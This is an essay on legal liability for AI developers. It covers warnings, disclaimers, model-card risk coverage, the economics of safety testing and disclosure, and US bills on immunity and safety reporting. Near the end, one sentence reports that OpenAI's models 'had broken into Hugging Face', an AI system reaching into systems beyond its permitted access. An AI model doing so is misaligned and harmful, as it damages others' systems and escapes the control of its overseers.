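Disclaimers may also become less effective as models improve. Tedone, a solicitor specialising in reputation, points out that users who come to trust AI will be more likely to read its output as fact, despite any disclaimer. An English court would probably also have rejected Walters's claim, but she suggests it might have done so for a different reason. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant has to show serious harm to their reputation, and a statement is unlikely to cause any if its only reader doesn't believe it.

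Walters never agreed to the disclaimers, but they still counted against him. A false statement damages someone's reputation only if a reader might believe it, so warning readers can protect the person the statement is about. But a warning to the retailer protects the warehouse worker only if the retailer acts on it.

### Ignoring a warning

When a customer ignores an adequate warning, an English court may reduce the damages for contributory negligence (the claimant's own carelessness). Pinsent Masons quote the UKJT as saying that the reduction depends on how much the claimant was at fault and how far that fault contributed to the harm. The reduction can never remove the developer's liability completely. A&O Shearman report that the UKJT thinks the defence is more likely to arise in commercial settings.

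If the retailer's wrong stock record costs it $30,000, and the court decides that the retailer was one-third responsible because it ignored instructions to keep backups, the developer would pay $20,000. The wording of the contract can remove this reduction. In *Barclays Bank v Fairclough Building* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that a party that breaks a strict promise can't reduce the damages by blaming the other side's carelessness. If the developer had promised that the agent would always ask before changing a record, and the agent didn't ask, the retailer could recover the full $30,000.

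American juries also compare fault in negligence cases, and in most states a claimant who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing. The injured worker did nothing wrong, but some states let the jury assign a share of the fault to the employer, here the retailer that failed to act on the warning. They allow this even though workers' compensation laws generally prevent employees from suing their employers for negligence. If the developer pays only its own share, the worker may be unable to recover the rest in court. The warning then saves the developer money at the expense of a worker who never saw it.

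### Why a warning can't replace a safer design

*Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (Texas Supreme Court, 1998) shows the main limit on what a warning can do. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel rim when the tyre exploded. A red and yellow label on the tyre warned never to do this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. Martinez had ignored every instruction on the label, but he had taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim and thought the sizes matched. His employer hadn't given him a working tyre-mounting machine.

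Martinez argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger type of bead (the wire-reinforced edge that holds a tyre to its rim), not that the warning was inadequate. A competitor had used the stronger bead since 1977, and Goodrich's own tests had shown by 1976 that mismatched tyres could explode. The jury held Goodrich wholly responsible and awarded Martinez and his family $5.5 million in compensation, which the court upheld after a deduction for their settlement with other companies.

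Goodrich relied on an older Restatement, under which a seller could assume that people would read and follow its warning. The Texas court preferred comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Under comment l, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of its product must generally do so, because users may miss a warning, forget it or have little reason to obey it. One of its examples is a worker who loses his balance on a moving refuse lorry and catches his foot in the machinery, despite a warning in large red letters to keep his feet away.

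The dissenting judges in Texas thought the label made the tyre reasonably safe, and pointed to how few accidents people had reported with tyres that carried it. The majority accepted that this evidence was relevant but left the jury to weigh it. So a good warning still helps a developer defend its design, because it reduces the remaining danger, but it doesn't settle whether the design was reasonably safe.

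Comment l also gives developers some protection, because an adequate warning will normally be enough if a maker can't reasonably remove a danger. Nobody has found a way to stop language models from inventing facts, so a developer that clearly warns its users about the errors that remain has a good defence. The stock agent's developer doesn't, because it could have prevented half the errors by restarting the agent every hour. A warning that was enough when nobody could fix a flaw will also stop being enough once a competitor sells a practical fix.

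### Do model cards name the risks that cause harm?

A developer can warn people only about the risks it thinks of. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, compares the risks developers describe with the harms that reach the news. It draws on 461,181 model cards, the shorter forerunners of system cards, collected from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had a section related to risk. In 52,983 of these, the developers had left the template's request for risk details in place.

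Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract and classify the risks. In samples, its results matched those of human reviewers for 90% of 50 cards when extracting risks and 84% of 50 risks when classifying them. After removing duplicates, they had 2,863 distinct risks from 2,672 cards. They then compared all the risks developers had mentioned, including repeats, with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms.

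| Type of risk | Share of risks named by developers | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

The largest gap concerns malicious use, such as fraud with faked videos. Rao and colleagues also found that many of the warnings were vague. One developer warned that a model "makes mistakes", and another that a video model "outputs realistic faces", without mentioning how fraudsters might use them. A court probably wouldn't consider either warning specific enough.

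The comparison covers mostly small developers, not the leading laboratories, whose system cards report extensive tests for misuse. The incidents come from news stories about all kinds of AI, not only the models with cards, so the figures can't show how often a particular developer failed to warn about a harm caused by its own model. Still, they suggest that a typical model card would give its developer little protection. Even a precise warning about fraud would do little good in a card, because the victim won't see it and the person who reads it may be the fraudster.

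### Three ways to warn the retailer

Suppose the stock agent's developer left out the hourly restarts, and the agent overwrote a record, costing the retailer $30,000 and injuring a warehouse worker. The developer could have published its warning in three ways. It could have put the error rate deep in a system card on its website. It could have sent the retailer a one-page notice before they signed the contract, with the error rate, the conditions that produce the errors, and instructions to keep backups and restart the agent every hour. Or it could have displayed the same notice before every long session.

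| Where the warning appears | Retailer's likely damages | Worker's claim for failure to warn | Worker's claim over the missing restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep in the system card | $30,000 | Strong | Strong |
| Notice sent before signing | Perhaps $20,000 | Weaker, if the developer could expect the retailer to act | Still strong |
| Message before each long session | Perhaps $20,000, but more if staff had reason to stop noticing it | Weaker, for the same reason | Still strong |

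The notice sent before signing helps the developer most. It reaches a manager who can change how the retailer uses the agent, and the developer can easily prove it arrived. It also gives the retailer a chance to refuse the deal or ask for better terms. A large retailer might lose some damages even if the warning was only in the card, because a court could expect a business of that size to investigate a supplier properly.

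A message before every session would probably work less well. A retailer that runs 200 long sessions a day would display the message 73,000 times a year and suffer about seven errors, so staff would soon learn to click past it. At five seconds a message, it would cost customers about $350,000 a year in staff time, as much as the approval step. Even if it prevented 10% of the errors, it would save only $40,000, a fifth of what automatic restarts would save.

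The developer could improve the message by showing it only when the agent is about to change a record whose product code is unusually similar to another, and by asking a person to confirm the change. Staff would have far fewer messages to read and a real chance to catch the mistake. But the developer would then have built an approval step, which is a safer design.

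## Should the law shield developers who publish their safety tests?

A developer that publishes its model's failures gives claimants evidence but often gets little protection, because few customers read system cards. Some lawmakers want to limit the liability of developers that publish. Their main argument is that liability discourages companies from testing their products and reporting the results, a problem economists have long studied in other industries.

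### When liability discourages testing

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, which would cause $50 million of harm if nobody fixed it. A test that reliably finds the flaw costs $1 million, and a fix costs $5 million. A developer that tests always pays for the test and pays for the fix one time in five, so testing costs it $2 million on average. If it doesn't test, the flaw causes $10 million of harm on average. Testing is clearly worthwhile for society, but the developer's own costs depend on the liability rule:

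| Liability rule | Average cost of testing, and fixing any flaw | Average cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2 million | $10 million |
| Negligence, if the developer ought to have known | $2 million | $10 million |
| Liability only for flaws the developer actually knew about | $2 million | $0 |

Only the last rule punishes testing. Under that rule, a developer that doesn't look for the flaw doesn't learn of it and pays no damages, so the test is a $2 million expense that benefits other people.

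In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how liability rules affect whether companies investigate risks. Under strict liability, a company looks for information whenever it is worth having, because the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk. Negligence has the same effect if courts also consider whether the company should have looked.

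English and American courts treat a developer as knowing what reasonable tests would have shown. But actual knowledge still matters for punitive damages, and for contract terms that lift a liability cap after wilful misconduct. A developer worried about either has some reason to avoid a test that might produce an embarrassing result.

The table's figures also depend on victims recovering all their losses. If they recover only a tenth, because most never learn what hurt them or can't afford to sue, then even under strict liability not testing costs the developer $1 million, which is less than the cost of testing.

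A duty to publish can make matters worse. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), compared requiring companies to publish what they know about their products' risks with letting them choose. Requiring publication is better for customers if companies know the same amount either way. But companies may choose to learn less about the risks if they can't keep quiet about a bad result.

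For example, suppose nobody is liable for harm, a test costs $1 million, and it has an 80% chance of a clean result. Ignoring the cost of fixing a flaw, the developer would earn an extra $3 million by advertising a clean result and lose $20 million of sales by publishing a bad one. If it can hide a bad result, testing gains it $1.4 million on average, because customers can't tell whether a silent company found a flaw or never tested. If it must publish, testing loses it $2.6 million on average, so it doesn't test. Polinsky and Shavell found a similar trade-off under negligence, but not under strict liability, where a company gains nothing by hiding a risk it will have to pay for.

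### Immunity in return for publication

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced that June, would give developers immunity for errors their products make when a "learned professional" uses them to serve a client. Learned professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, hold a licence, owe their clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment.

Before release, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, and keep both up to date. The specification includes the hidden instructions that shape the model's behaviour and any constitution used in training. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of "the known limitations, failure modes, and appropriate domains of use".

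The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering "a new and material failure mode". If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. The immunity would not cover "recklessness or willful misconduct", and people could still sue under state law for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

The RISE Act would change little for a lawyer who cites cases invented by a general chatbot, because the chatbot's developer already has a strong defence against that lawyer. It would matter much more to a patient whose doctor relied on an AI tool that misses tumours. In *Uniroyal Goodrich v Martinez*, a clear warning didn't protect the maker of an exploding tyre. Under the Act, however, a developer that documented the missed tumours would be immune even if a cheap fix existed, unless its conduct was reckless.

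The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. The bill was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly (SB 3444), offered protection against much larger claims. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" them and had published both a protocol explaining how it tests for and guards against such harms and a report summarising the results for the model.

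The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime for a person. News reports left out the requirement about the cause. If a terrorist used a model to make a nerve agent that killed 100 people, the victims' families could not sue a developer that had been merely careless. They could still sue if he had used it to plan an attack with ordinary explosives, or if the nerve agent had killed 60 people and injured nobody else.

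The conditions were also easy to meet. A developer had to follow its protocol only until it released the model, and could redact any proprietary information. It didn't have to publish either document if it did "not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer that reasonably failed to foresee a new danger would therefore have kept its immunity without publishing either document.

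### OpenAI's change of position

The bill got little attention until April 2026, when Wired reported that OpenAI supported it. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes part of that report, in which Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said the bill had a slim chance of passing.

Anthropic opposed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes the company's Cesar Fernandez calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". An OpenAI spokesperson had defended the bill's approach as reducing the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

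Legal scholars sided with Anthropic. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness holds developers to a very low standard. Gabriel Weil, who wants courts to widen developers' liability, thought the bill offered near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

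In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote on OpenAI's behalf in testimony to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement. The newsletter Transformer obtained the testimony and quoted it in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

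This explanation is hard to accept. The bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer. Developers also had to publish only if they wanted immunity, so without the immunity the bill would have done almost nothing for safety.

The Illinois Senate moved SB3444's committee deadline three times and sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the bill's official record (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless lawmakers revive it.

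### Publication without immunity

Three states require large developers to publish safety information and give them no immunity for doing so. California acted first, in September 2025. Under its statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a frontier model, which the law defines by the computing power used to train it, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, which they can do in a system card.

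The law also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers added the good-faith exception and cut the proposed maximum penalty from $10 million.

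A comment on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That is plausible for interviews and blog posts, but less of a problem for the required reports, because a developer that leaves out its results also breaks the law. The good-faith exception should also protect a developer whose honest estimate turns out to be wrong.

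The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same ban on false statements and the same exception, but raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

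New York's Act expressly gives individuals no right to sue over violations, and it allows a developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. California's Act has no clause on private lawsuits, and only the Attorney General can seek its penalty. But an injured person could argue that a developer's violation helps to prove negligence, because California courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent.

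Both laws preserve people's existing rights, so someone injured by a model in New York can still sue the developer for negligence and quote the documents the law required it to publish.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, a successor to the bill that Anthropic had supported. Illinois was the first state to require independent annual audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The audits start in 2028, and all three states leave enforcement to their attorneys general (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

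The version of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that the Illinois Senate passed gives a developer 30 days to publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. A claimant could use the summary much like a system card, because it is the developer's own statement. The auditor's report is someone else's statement, so it might be harder to use as proof that its findings are true, but it could show that the developer had notice of a problem.

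OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

All three laws concern catastrophes, which they define as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. They don't require a developer to publish how often its agent overwrites stock records, or a score like the one the Raines quote against OpenAI. Developers still publish such figures voluntarily, although most current lawsuits concern ordinary failures and individual deaths. Fear of lawsuits is therefore most likely to keep a result private where no law requires publication.

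A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), would make testing part of the liability rule. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the judiciary committee. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*, developers would be liable for negligent design, including inadequate testing or auditing, and for failing to give adequate warnings. They would also be strictly liable for defective systems. Developers could not avoid liability by not testing, so in the example above it would be much cheaper to test.

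The bill would let individuals and attorneys general sue in federal court within four years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. It would also cover harm that occurred before it became law, if the claimant sued afterwards. This would help existing victims but could not improve tests developers have already run.

| Law or bill | What the developer gets for publishing | Can a victim of its carelessness sue? | Status |
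|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professional use | No | Introduced in June 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for critical harms | No | Back in the Assignments Committee since May 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | Yes, under existing law | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | Yes, under existing law | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing | Yes, under existing law | Mostly in force from January 2027 |
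| AI LEAD Act | Nothing | Yes, under a new federal law | Introduced in September 2025 |

### Keeping safety reports out of court

A narrower kind of protection leaves the developer liable but stops claimants from using its safety reports as evidence. A US federal statute does this for aviation accident investigations by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's reports in lawsuits for damages. Courts apply the ban to the Board's conclusions about the cause but generally admit its investigators' factual findings, so a victim's family can give those facts to its own expert.

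The English Court of Appeal took the opposite view in *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014). It allowed the family of a passenger killed in a plane crash to use the official investigators' report against the pilot, despite the argument that this would make people less willing to help investigators.

The aviation rule is a poor model for system cards, because it covers reports that an independent agency writes after an accident, whereas a developer writes its own card before release. It better fits the incident reports that developers must now send to state governments. California requires a report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, and New York requires one within 72 hours. Both states exempt these reports from public records requests, but neither law makes them inadmissible, so a claimant could still demand the developer's own copy.

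American hospitals have stronger protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, claimants generally can't obtain the analyses of mistakes that hospitals prepare for specialist safety organisations. The patient's medical records stay available, so a victim can still prove what happened. The protection doesn't cover records that a hospital keeps for other purposes. In *Charles v Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's highest court ordered a hospital to hand over incident reports because state law required the hospital to make them. By the same reasoning, a developer could not expect such protection for a risk report that California requires it to publish.

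Other companies have asked judges to create a similar rule, which American lawyers call the self-critical analysis privilege. It began with *Bredice v Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge kept the minutes of a hospital's staff reviews from the family of a dead patient. Few courts have extended it to ordinary safety reviews. In *Dowling v American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to keep a ship's safety reviews from an injured seaman. It doubted that companies would stop reviewing safety for fear of lawsuits, because they have other good reasons to continue, including avoiding accidents and the claims that follow.

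The court in *Dowling* also held that a document can't qualify unless its owner has kept it confidential. A published system card would fail this test, so relying on the privilege would encourage a developer to keep its results secret.

English law has no privilege that shields developers who publish their safety tests. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a widow wanted the Board's internal report on the collision that killed her husband. The Board had prepared it partly for its lawyers and partly to improve safety. The House of Lords ordered the Board to hand it over because preparing for litigation wasn't the report's dominant purpose. A developer's routine evaluations would be even harder to protect.

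The closest precedent for protecting published information is a 1998 statute on the millennium bug, which people feared would make old software fail on 1 January 2000. Congress wanted companies to share what they knew about their systems, but many refused because they expected to be sued. The statute largely stopped claimants from using a company's public statements about its readiness to prove that those statements were true. The company was still responsible for its software, and claimants could look for other evidence.

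A similar rule for system cards would make publishing less risky without taking away anyone's claim. A retailer suing over a wrong stock record could not show the court the published error rate, but could demand the test data behind it. However, the retailer would still have learned about the flaw from the card. If publishing costs developers money mainly by prompting more people to sue, the rule would remove only part of that cost.

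### Candour or compensation

The best argument for a shield is that a published test result helps many people who don't pay for it. Customers can take precautions, competitors can check their own models for the same flaw, and researchers can look for a fix. The developer gets only some of these benefits but faces all the extra lawsuits, so it will probably publish less than would be best for everyone. A shield could also make system cards plainer, since the developer's lawyers would have less reason to insist on vague wording.

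But a shield that covers compensation weakens the developer's reason to fix the flaws its tests reveal. Suppose that, in the example at the start of this section, publishing the test results made the developer immune from paying compensation. It could spend $1 million on the test, publish the flaw and leave it unfixed, rather than spend $2 million on average to test and fix. Victims would bear $10 million of harm on average.

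The RISE Act and SB 3444 both deny immunity for recklessness, which would probably cover a developer that refused to spend $5 million to prevent $50 million of harm. But recklessness usually depends on what the defendant knew. A developer that had never run the test would normally be careless rather than reckless, so it would keep its immunity. This exception therefore brings back the one rule in the example that penalizes developers for testing.

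A bill could avoid this by granting immunity only to developers that test thoroughly, but neither bill does so effectively. The RISE Act compares a developer's model card with its competitors' cards, but only on how rigorously they describe the evaluations. SB 3444 would have let each developer write its own testing protocol. Companies could satisfy both bills with documents that look thorough but reveal little. This is a realistic worry because Rao and colleagues found vague model cards.

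If lawmakers want to reward developers for publishing safety tests, protection from punitive damages would be better than immunity. An honest test result can hurt a company most through punitive damages, which can be very large, as in *Benavides v Tesla*. A developer that promptly published a flaw and took reasonable steps to fix it could be exempt from these damages but would still have to compensate anyone it carelessly injured.

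Lawmakers who insist on full immunity should at least provide another source of compensation. Congress did this for vaccines in 1986, when manufacturers were threatening to leave the market because of lawsuits. It restricted claims against them and set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured people without proof of fault. Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 includes a fund, so a patient harmed by a careless developer's tool would have to seek compensation from the doctor, who may have done nothing wrong.
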